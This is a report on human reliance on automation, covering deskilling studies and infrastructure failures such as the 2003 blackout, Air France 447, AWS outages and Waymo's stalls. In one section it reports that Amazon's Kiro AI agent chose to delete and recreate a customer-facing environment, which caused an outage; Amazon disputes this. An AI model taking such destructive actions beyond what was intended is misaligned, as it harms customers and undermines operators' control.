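In Chanda and colleagues' study, when the AI was wrong and physicians saw no supporting source, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they judged that at least one source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. Citations also helped physicians accept good advice, raising the rate at which they corrected their own mistakes from 34% to 77%.

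Citations may not have caused all of this, since the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians judged the sources, and a physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, despite instructions to rate the two separately. Some errors may also have been more plausible than others, with sources that appeared to support them. Even so, Chanda and colleagues show that people can check the sources, as a careful user would, and still end up more confident in the wrong answer, in which case more checking would not help much.

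*AI Consilium* also cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify independently. This may be a particular problem for infrastructure, where operators can often test a recommendation only by acting on it.

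Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. The most experienced radiologists resisted them more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still misread over half of the mammograms that came with one. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and that biased output greatly reduced the improvement. The people who benefit most from AI advice may therefore be those least able to catch its errors, which is more serious if relying on the advice also keeps them from gaining experience.

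Telling people to be sceptical is also not enough. In the art experiment that Liu reanalysed, participants who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). Some of them were probably ignoring the AI. The dermatology professionals in Liu's data kept 85% of their correct answers when given wrong advice, but accepted correct advice only 10% of the time when they were mistaken. Counting only the errors they followed would make them look careful, even though they rejected most of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes.

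### When reliability suddenly drops

In most of these experiments, errors are scattered among good advice. A chess experiment by Chong and colleagues, also in Liu's reanalysis, more closely resembles the breakdown of a system people have learned to trust. One group received advice on 20 problems from an AI that was right 80% of the time. For the last ten problems, the AI was right only 20% of the time.

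Before the change, participants chose good moves 69.6% of the time. Over the next five problems this fell to 20.8%, almost exactly the AI's own success rate, and over the last five it rose to 32.8%. The moves people picked before seeing the advice showed no comparable fall, so they had not become worse at chess. Part of the drop came from losing good advice, and would have happened if the AI had been switched off. But people also kept following the advice after it had become wrong about 80% of the time.

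The partial recovery is the damping side of the operator loop, and it was slow here, even though the AI was wrong in four out of five problems. Of 48 participants whose earlier performance was good enough for the calculation, only about 8% returned to at least 90% of their previous level in the last five problems. If the AI's success rate had fallen from 80% to 70%, participants would have had far less evidence that anything had changed. A system could probably deteriorate gradually for a long time before its users noticed.

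Liu also raises the possibility that a shared AI model gives everyone in a team the same wrong recommendation. Suppose three colleagues each know the right answer, and each has a 35% chance of abandoning it after seeing the AI's error. The chance that all three abandon it is about 4% if they decide independently, but 35% if their decisions depend entirely on how convincing the error is, because then either all of them abandon it or none do. In that case, adding a fourth colleague who sees the same recommendation would not reduce the chance.

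## Do people lose skill and judgement as they rely on automation?

The chess players who followed an AI's bad advice had not become worse at chess, but skill does not fade in a single session. Over months or years, people may lose skills they once had (deskilling), and those who start work after a task is automated may never acquire them. Even someone who practises every day may gradually adopt the machine's errors if its answers shape their idea of a right answer.

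People usually do worse when they lose a useful tool, which doesn't in itself show that they have lost any skill. Let U₀ be how well they did unaided before they had the tool, A how well they do with it, and U₁ how well they do after losing it. Then

A − U₁ = (A − U₀) + (U₀ − U₁)

A − U₀ is the help the tool gave, and U₀ − U₁ is lost skill. For example, a clerk might process 60 invoices an hour before getting new software (U₀) and 100 with it (A). If the rate returns to 60 when the software is taken away (U₁), the clerk has lost only the tool's help. If it falls to 45, the clerk has lost skill as well. Few studies measure all three quantities, so it is often hard to tell the two losses apart.

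### Pilots without their computers

A modern airliner automates much of the mental work of flying as well as the physical work. The autopilot moves the controls, the flight management computer follows the route, and an alerting system reports failed instruments. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested what 16 pilots from US airlines could do without these aids. The pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA.

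The pilots had retained their hand-flying skills fairly well, although only two of them practised with both the autopilot and its guidance display switched off. During arrivals and approaches, they did not make significantly more errors in course, speed or altitude with less automation. On arrival, they strayed from 8% of assigned speeds with the autopilot on and between 15% and 23% when flying by hand. However, with so few pilots, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

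The pilots' navigation was worse. None of them ever practised navigating by radio beacons alone, which is how crews navigated before the computer. Almost all could still tune the equipment and fly to a beacon, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven of the 16 misplaced the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Four read a lower altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without an error of this kind.

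The researchers also disabled the alerting system without telling the pilots, and then made three instruments or sets of instruments fail.

| Failure | Pilots who remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lags | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Pilot's heading indicator is wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
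| All airspeed readings are wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument. All five who did not check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. The airspeed failure was harder because no instrument showed the true speed. Half the pilots triggered the stall warning between four and 13 times, and only five of the 16 added thrust when it first sounded.

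Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and had no earlier results to compare, so they could not measure how much skill each pilot had lost. They describe a 1971 experiment that provides part of the missing comparison. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots retained their control of the aircraft well, but their recall of procedures and other mental skills deteriorated significantly. Those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas an airline pilot can follow the route in their head while the computer flies.

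Pilots who don't keep their minds on the flight may lose more skill. Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those who more often reported thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots have let their skills fade by leaving the work to the computer, but people whose minds wander may also navigate worse for other reasons. Disuse alone doesn't easily explain why pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the failures no better than the rest. The reason may be that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

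### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Colonoscopy allows a more direct test with current AI. Doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while the AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. They can switch the AI off and count the adenomas they find without it. They often find more with it on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues in which AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

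*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The detection rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. If lost skill caused the whole fall, doctors lost that skill within three months.

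The study was observational and compared different patients at different times, so there are other possible explanations. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved before AI was introduced. Either their own searching had declined by more than the AI could make up for, or something else lowered detection both with and without AI.

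A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure is less well established than counting adenomas, but it doesn't require a laboratory.

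| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its starting level. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same. The trial is evidence against a large, lasting loss, but it does not rule out a moderate one. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp runs from 24% lower to 12% higher than at the start, so their true rate after AI could have been as low as about 23%. Among the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning may have hidden a loss, because they gained well over a year of practice between the first phase and the last.

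The two studies also measured different things. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, the Polish doctors examined some patients without AI while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when AI is on. If doctors carry that habit into examinations without AI, they would find fewer adenomas at first and recover after they stop using AI altogether. This would be closer to complacency than to lost skill, but it would still matter in an emergency, because automation fails while people are in the habit of using it. The Polish figures may therefore better indicate how people perform in the first hours of a failure, and the Norwegian figures how they perform in the months that follow.

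A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found no decline in unassisted detection over three years, though doctors could also have improved through ordinary practice in that time. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent.

### Skills that beginners never learn

All the pilots in the simulator study had first learned to fly on basic instruments, so Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result for hand-flying may not hold for future pilots who train differently. To find out whether automation stops people learning, researchers have to compare beginners who trained with it to beginners who trained without it.

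Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, made this comparison for six doctors learning colonoscopy. Those who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies. Six doctors are too few to rule out differences in talent or teaching, but the result is plausible. An AI that marks a polyp on the screen shows beginners what to look for just when they might have missed it. Software that gives a finished answer teaches much less, as an accounting firm discovered.

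### The firm that switched off its software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a northern European firm of nearly 1,000 people that kept accounts for other companies. Its work included tracking how clients' buildings and machinery lost value. Local rules let companies write down an asset on one schedule in their accounts and on another for tax, so accountants had to track the difference for years. The firm's software did this automatically and produced finished tax reports. In 2015, after seven years, managers dropped it to simplify the firm's systems, and the accountants went back to spreadsheets.

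Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two schedules, because the accountants had not known that the old software had been recording them. The firm had to bring in consultants from the software's maker to trace the errors. The firm had relied on one employee to keep up with the rules and teach everyone else, and that person had left soon after the change.

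The firm lost both a tool and skill. The work would have taken even an expert longer in a spreadsheet, but an expert would have known about the missing step. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, describes one accountant who had forgotten how to do the work and another who had never learned it because she had always had the software. The evidence comes from interviews, not tests of skill, and the researchers found only three people who had used both the old system and the new one. It shows that a firm can lose skill this way, but not how often this happens.

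It also shows how an amplifying loop can run for years without anyone noticing. The software was so reliable that the accountants stopped checking its reports, rarely opened its explanations and paid little attention in training. As they understood less, they would have found it harder to do the work by hand, which gave them more reason to rely on the software. Managers saw good results and did not insist on training. In the operator loop, visible failures prompt people to start checking again, but nobody noticed any mistakes in this software's work.

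The accountants did recover. They studied the regulations, took courses and wrote their own manuals. They also copied the old software's tax form into a spreadsheet and compared their calculations with its past records. Operators in a blackout would not have time to do this.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy from 31 March until 28 April 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used the ban to study financial analysts, who forecast companies' earnings. It compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies and could still use ChatGPT.

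During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, analysts there issued fewer forecasts than their foreign counterparts, and forecasts became less accurate. Mirova, an investment company, puts the fall in the number of forecasts at 29% in its summary of an earlier version of the study. The effects were larger among analysts whose previous reports looked more like AI-written text, which suggests that losing ChatGPT caused them.

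The Italian analysts' worse performance without ChatGPT looks like the loss of a useful tool rather than a loss of skill. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, and the analysts had kept making forecasts throughout, unlike the pilots whom Mengelkoch and colleagues kept from flying for four months. The comparison with foreign analysts measures how much worse the Italian analysts did without ChatGPT than with it, or A − U₁. To show that they had lost skill, a study would have to find that they did worse than before ChatGPT existed, after allowing for other changes.

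Programmers responded differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, in Italy and other European countries. During Italy's ChatGPT ban, less experienced programmers there briefly produced more, while experienced ones slowed down on routine tasks. The beginners' output should have fallen if they had already become unable to program without ChatGPT. Some Italians got around the ban with software that hides a user's location, so both studies may understate the effect of a complete shutdown.

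The ban probably reduced analysts' skill little or not at all, but it did affect the market. In a 2023 working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu and colleagues report that the gap between buying and selling prices widened for Italian shares, which made trading more expensive. The gap widened less for companies with more foreign investors, whom the ban did not affect. This is a small example of correlated behaviour, because many people in one country lost the same tool on the same day. But the ban also lowered the value of the companies most exposed to AI by about 9% relative to similar European firms, and doubts about their prospects may have helped widen the gap.

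### How an AI's bias becomes a person's own

A biased AI can make people less accurate without reducing their skill. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, people looked at groups of faces and judged whether each group was happier or sadder on average. They had a slight bias towards answering "sad". An AI trained on their answers had a stronger bias towards "sad", and new participants who worked with it became more likely to answer "sad" themselves.

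An AI can exaggerate a bias just by predicting people's answers as accurately as possible. Suppose that 53 out of 100 people call an ambiguous picture sad. A program scored on correct predictions does best by always saying "sad", which is right 53% of the time. If it matched the people by saying "sad" at random 53% of the time, it would be right only 50.2% of the time (0.53² + 0.47²). The highest-scoring program therefore says "sad" 100% of the time, although only 53% of people do. Real pictures contain other clues, so the effect would usually be smaller.

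People amplified one another's biases significantly less than the AI did. Glickman and Sharot attribute the difference partly to the AI's tendency to exaggerate and partly to how people see AI. Participants often did not realise how much the AI had influenced them, which made them more susceptible.

A simple model shows when the bias would keep growing. Let b be people's bias, and suppose that an AI trained on their answers has a bias of ab. If people then move a fraction w of the way towards the AI, their new bias is

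b′ = b + w(ab − b) = b[1 + w(a − 1)]

If people talk to others with the same bias as their own, a is 1 and their bias stays the same. If an AI triples the bias (a = 3) and people move a fifth of the way towards the AI's position (w = 0.2), their bias grows by 40% each round. A bias of 3 percentage points becomes 4.2, then 5.9, then 8.2. This growth continues only if developers keep retraining the AI on the answers of people it has already influenced.

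Learning the right answers can stop people's bias from growing. If feedback removes a fraction c of the bias after each round, the bias shrinks when (1 − c) × 1.4 is below 1, so c has to be more than about 29%. An accurate AI can also help, as people who worked with one in the experiments became more accurate.

Unlike the chess players, participants carried the AI's bias into their own judgements. If this happens at work, switching off a faulty system will not immediately remove its errors. But these were short experiments on perceptual, emotional and social judgements, and they don't show how long the bias would last in a professional who regularly learns the right answer.

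### Control rooms and trading floors

The pilots are the group in these studies most similar to control-room operators. Both supervise reliable machines and may suddenly have to work out what is happening from conflicting readings, which the pilots often did badly. But severe faults are rare with or without automation, so operators of an older, manual plant may also have had little practice at diagnosing them. A fair test would give the same unfamiliar fault to operators who regularly do this work by hand and to others who leave it to a machine.

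Hendrikse, an aviation law researcher who used to work in air traffic services, writes on allAfrica that she surveyed air traffic controllers in several countries. They reported complacency, too much reliance on automation and fading manual skills, and said their workload rose when automation failed. She does not say how many reported each problem, and people may misjudge their own skill, as the accountants did. Still, the controllers' reports match Bainbridge's fear that people would get more work just when they were least ready for it.

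The Italian ban provides evidence about financial analysts, who work over hours or days, but little about the staff who supervise trading programs. Nobody could take over by hand from a program that trades within milliseconds, so the supervisors' skill matters for slower decisions, such as when to switch the program off and what to do with the shares it has bought.

Researchers at Santander's AI laboratory treat the loss of such judgement as a risk. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) score each job from 0 to 1 according to how hard its knowledge is to write down, how hard that knowledge would be to get back and how much depends on it. They recommend keeping the human role if the score is 0.70 or above. A senior job in their example scores 0.56, and they assume that scores rise by 0.03 a year as AI takes over routine cases, so it would reach 0.70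 in just under five years. The laboratory's staff chose the weights for the three factors by consensus, and the paper does not measure how quickly bankers lose skill.

Drifting judgement may be harder to correct among traders than among grid operators. Operators can quickly see from the grid's frequency that a demand forecast was wrong, because the frequency does not depend on what they believe, though they learn little from it about how they would judge a rare emergency. Because prices depend partly on traders' beliefs, many traders who have learned the same error from the same AI can push a price towards the AI's forecast by buying, and for a while they will seem to have been right.

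## Did dependence make real infrastructure failures worse?

Experiments show that people miss faults and lose skills when they rely on automation, but few show how much harm this does when a real system breaks down. Official investigations and companies' own accounts are more useful for that, provided one asks the same four questions about each failure: what started it, what the automation did, what people were relying on, and whether less dependence would have changed the outcome. The last question is the hardest because nobody can rerun a blackout, although investigators can sometimes model one or find people who coped with a similar fault.

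### The 2003 blackout in North America

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario and cut off about 50 million people. *August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, traces the start of the blackout to computer failures and trees. FirstEnergy, which served Cleveland and Akron, had let trees grow too close to its high-voltage lines. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three lines touched trees and shut off while carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency limits. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

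FirstEnergy's operators didn't know this was happening because their alarm software had frozen shortly after 14:14, and nothing in the system warned them of the failure. The software had stalled while processing one alarm, and new data piled up behind it. When the server running it failed at 14:41, the backup system moved the frozen software to a second server, which failed 13 minutes later. The servers automatically paged the company's IT staff, who restarted the first one at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem. They didn't ask the control room whether the alarms were working again.

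The rest of the control system still collected accurate data, so FirstEnergy's operators could have checked the grid screen by screen. A neighbouring utility, AEP, also phoned them at 14:32 and 15:19 about a line that had briefly shut off. They told AEP on the first call that they had seen nothing, and on the second that they had no alarm and so saw no problem. At 15:42 one of the operators finally told the IT staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick."

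The operators showed automation bias in the form of an omission, giving more weight to the absence of an alarm than to reports from people who could see the other end of the line. They were probably complacent too, because an experienced operator told investigators that the alarms failed quite often. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry body then responsible for the grid's reliability, blames the operators for not suspecting a failure during more than 90 minutes without new alarms.

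The regional grid coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check. But an analyst there turned off the automatic trigger for its main monitoring program while fixing a fault, forgot to turn it back on and went to lunch. For most of the time between 12:15 and 15:34, MISO could not properly assess the grid.

At 16:05:57 a fourth high-voltage line shut off, and the blackout spread out of control. The task force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total load, could have prevented this. If operators had known that the first line shut off at 15:05, they would have had an hour to make the cut, or perhaps only 40 minutes, since the task force also warns that it may already have been too late by 15:46. Blacking out part of a city on purpose is a hard decision, but FirstEnergy's predecessor in Cleveland cut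 off some customers in June 1994 to stop the voltage from collapsing.

Even if the operators on duty in 2003 had known earlier, that might not have been enough. They had never experienced a major disturbance or trained for one on a simulator, and FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely.

Reliance on the alarms very probably made the blackout worse, but more automation could have helped. Some other utilities had relays that cut demand when voltage fell. Northern Ohio had few automatic safeguards apart from relays that responded to low frequency, like those that contained Britain's 2019 blackout. Its low-frequency relays did not help because frequency stayed normal while the lines were failing.

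Automation spread the failure after the fourth line shut off. The relay on that line had disconnected it because low voltage and high current looked like a short circuit, though there was none. Over the next few minutes, relays across the region disconnected lines and generators to protect them from damage, which put more strain on the rest. By then, no operator could have reacted fast enough, however alert.

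### Air France Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. At cruising altitude, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the airspeed readings disagreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off, as did the protection that normally keeps pilots from stalling the aircraft. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The rest of the aircraft was in working order, and the initial fault made each airspeed display wrong for about a minute at most.

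The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. One pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute while losing speed. In less than a minute it was outside the conditions in which it could keep flying. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off.

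The automation made the problem harder to diagnose. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings differed, but no message on the pilots' screens showed this clearly. Guidance bars on the main displays disappeared and reappeared, sometimes indicating that the pilots should raise the nose.

The stall warning also created a harmful feedback loop. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the system treated its readings of the wings' angle to the air as invalid and turned the warning off. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings could become valid again and restart the warning. At least twice, the pilot apparently reacted by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

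Dependence fits this case better than complacency. The autopilot disconnected without advance notice, and French investigators considered the crew's surprise normal. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies, and their simulator exercise on losing airspeed readings was set shortly after take-off. Like the accountant who had always had the software, they had apparently never learned this part of the job. The investigators also thought the pilot may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall, which is true only while its protections are on.

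More practice would probably have improved the Air France crew's chances, and the investigators recommended it. But the 747 pilots in the NASA simulator also struggled with a similar failure. Better equipment might also have prevented the accident. Air France had decided in April to replace its probes with a model that seemed to cope better with ice crystals, and the first batch arrived six days before the crash. Dependence on the autopilot, along with poorly designed warnings, probably helped turn a brief instrument fault into a fatal accident.

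### Amazon's October 2025 outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Its October 2025 outage began with a fault in conventional automation, not AI. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, software meant to keep a database service available made the service unreachable.

Programs find a service on the internet by looking up its name in a directory, the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns numerical addresses. AWS's DynamoDB database service has hundreds of thousands of directory records, which automation keeps up to date. One program writes plans that list the machines to which traffic should go. Three copies of a second program put the plans into effect, each working independently so that the others can carry on if one fails. At 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October, two of the copies interfered with each other:

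1. The first copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then met unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the second copy put a much newer plan into effect and began deleting old ones.
3. The first copy's check was now out of date, and it overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted that old plan, although it was now in use, and this removed every address for the database service in the Virginia region.

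None of the three copies could then apply another plan, so people had to repair the record. AWS used three copies to make the service more resilient, but the fault arose from an interaction between two of them. The precaution therefore helped cause the failure, as one did at the Fermi reactor.

Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored all the addresses by 02:25. But the outage lasted until 14:20, so more than four-fifths of it came after the repair. While the database was down, the system that manages AWS's physical servers lost its registrations for many of them. It then tried to renew so many registrations at once that they expired before it could finish, and the repeated attempts filled its queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 04:14 engineers began limiting new work and restarting the system's machines, and by 05:28 it had registered all the servers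 again.

A backlog of network settings then left some new servers without working connections. Automatic health checks tested these servers too early, failed them, and removed working equipment from service. When a later check succeeded, the equipment returned to service, then failed again. The extra work slowed the checks and led the automation to withdraw more capacity. At 09:36 engineers switched off the automatic withdrawal, which brought the healthy equipment back into use.

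This outage fits the view that results depend on gain and delay. One program acted on old information, as the late devices did in the worked example, and the health checks responded too strongly to a temporary delay. One of AWS's planned remedies would limit how much capacity the checks can remove, which would lower their gain.

Human dependence explains much less of the outage. AWS had to rely on automation, since people could hardly keep hundreds of thousands of records current by hand, but nothing in its account suggests that the engineers had stopped paying attention or forgotten how to repair the records. They had no rehearsed way to restart the server manager, and AWS is now building tests of that recovery. Rehearsal might have saved part of the three hours between 02:25 and 05:28. Looser links between services would probably have saved more time, because so many of AWS's own systems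 needed the same database. The account doesn't mention complacency, but that is only weak evidence that there was none, because a company has reasons to say little about its staff's mistakes.

### Waymo's cars in a dark city

Waymo's driverless taxis, which use current AI, depended on people during San Francisco's power cut of 20 December 2025. The cut affected nearly a third of the city, or up to 130,000 customers according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark at major junctions, and some of the taxis stopped in the road.

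Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but occasionally ask for confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests came in a burst that created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the traffic jams. Mission Local (2025) reports that Waymo announced a suspension of service shortly after 7 pm and had cars back on the road by Sunday afternoon.

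A confirmation step can work well for years and then fail abruptly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten remote workers can each answer 60 requests an hour, or 600 in total. If cars send 500 requests an hour, the workers can keep up. If an outage raises this to 900, the backlog grows by 300 an hour. After two hours, 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes an hour to reach the front. The workers are as quick and careful as before, but requests now arrive faster than they can answer them, just as the seventh late device pushed the worked example past its limit.

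Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) points out that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean releasing particular cars first. That is hard if remote staff deal with each car separately.

The cars would probably have stalled less if they had depended less on human confirmation, and Waymo is now reducing that dependence by giving them information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. But Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and relaxing them could let more mistakes through. The company says the confirmations had worked in smaller outages, so whether they helped or harmed depended on the size of the outage.

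It isn't clear how much the cars worsened the gridlock. Waymo attributes it mainly to the failed traffic lights, and its account omits the number of requests and the length of the waits. A fair comparison would include how long ordinary cars took to cross the same junctions. The low crash rates in Waymo's safety record don't measure this either, because a car can block a street without hitting anything.

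### Amazon's AI-assisted changes

The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) linked outages at AWS to its own AI coding tools. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, an AI agent, make certain changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Other employees linked an earlier outage to Amazon Q Developer, an AI chatbot that helps engineers write code.

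Amazon disputes this account. Its statement in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* calls the December event brief and extremely limited, and blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. Amazon also says in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’* that Kiro normally asks for permission before acting, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

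The two accounts could both be true, since an AI agent may have chosen a destructive action that an engineer's excessive permissions allowed. An engineer with the same permissions might have deleted the environment by hand, which supports Amazon's emphasis on access. But permissions matter more when software can choose and carry out a series of actions quickly, so the AI is still relevant even if the cause is called user error.

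Neither account shows whether the engineer had checked Kiro's plan or had reason to distrust it, so complacency is possible but unproven. Amazon then introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for changes. A reviewer who understood what the plan would do might have prevented the deletion. The Financial Times also reports that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. That target could encourage reliance, but it doesn't show that the developers could no longer do the work themselves.

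Amazon's shopping business later examined its own series of outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) describes an internal briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among several contributing factors and mentioned new uses of AI for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards. The note is stronger evidence than anonymous criticism because Amazon's own staff wrote it for a meeting about the failures. But it doesn't show that AI was the main cause, or how many of the outages would have happened without it.

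Press reports are also unclear about the number of outages. Rogelberg (2026), in *Fortune*, refers to one outage related to AI-assisted coding, then cites a *Financial Times* report of several. Much of the coverage draws on that newspaper's reporting, so many of the articles are not independent confirmation. The evidence supports better checks on AI-assisted changes, but it doesn't establish that dependence on AI made the outages worse.

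### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

An accident can involve automation and confused pilots without involving complacency. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both cases, a sensor wrongly indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. A Boeing system called MCAS then adjusted the tail to push the nose down, and did so again after the pilots countered it.

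MCAS acted on data from one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. The Lion Air crew did not know the system existed, so they could not have neglected to monitor it. They were not following bad advice either, because they spent much of the flight fighting its commands.

The Ethiopian crew had more information, because Boeing and the US regulator had issued instructions after the first crash. As instructed, the pilots switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, but they could not adjust the tail by hand at the aircraft's high speed. They later restored power to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They may have handled the emergency imperfectly, but that isn't evidence that they had checked the automation too little.

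Pilot skill could make a difference. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the electric motor and landed safely. But the design relied heavily on pilots to respond quickly and correctly, and Boeing had assumed they would recognise the problem within seconds. Pilots could hardly have been more vigilant about a system missing from the manual. Boeing would probably have prevented both crashes if it had relied less on pilots recognising the problem so quickly and on a single sensor.

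### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. The blackout involved plenty of automatic equipment, but the published causes don't include people trusting it too much. The final report, published by the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E, 2026), came from a 49-member expert panel chaired by experts from two operators that the blackout had not affected. The panel blamed a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid reductions in output, and power plants disconnecting.

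Voltage varies from place to place on a connected grid, unlike frequency, which is the same throughout apart from brief swings. Voltage depends strongly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without delivering net energy. Too much reactive power in one area raises the voltage there, and the voltage rises further if a generator that was absorbing some of it disconnects. Voltage can also rise when lines carry less power.

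Automatic protection can create an amplifying loop. Suppose ten power plants disconnect at voltages spaced 0.3 percentage points apart, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 0.4 points. Once the first plant disconnects, the voltage passes the second plant's limit, and eventually all ten disconnect. If the limits were 0.5 points apart, the first disconnection would not trigger the second. Each device protects its own plant in both cases, but whether the disconnections spread depends on how close together the limits are and how much each disconnection raises the voltage.

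The numbers are invented, but the real blackout included a cascade of this kind. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes it as the first in continental Europe's connected grid in which plants disconnected in a cascade while voltage rose. According to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, manufacturers' data showed that many inverters connecting small solar installations to the grid had also switched off because of high voltage, which could happen even when voltage on the main transmission grid was within acceptable limits.

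Automatic disconnection protects equipment from excessive voltage. Voltage control is a separate function that should make disconnection unnecessary, and in one respect Spain had automated it too little. Many wind and solar plants kept a fixed ratio of reactive power to delivered power instead of adjusting their reactive power to the local voltage. Adjusting it might have damped the voltage rise, although settings that were too strong or too slow could have caused new swings.

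The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) lists delayed responses among the causes. A delay can come from slow equipment or from a procedure that gives people too little time, so it doesn't show that anyone was complacent. Blaming operators' reliance on automation would require evidence that they had ignored warnings or could no longer do a necessary task. The main causes the panel listed instead involve voltage control and the interaction of protective devices.

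### Verdicts on the seven cases

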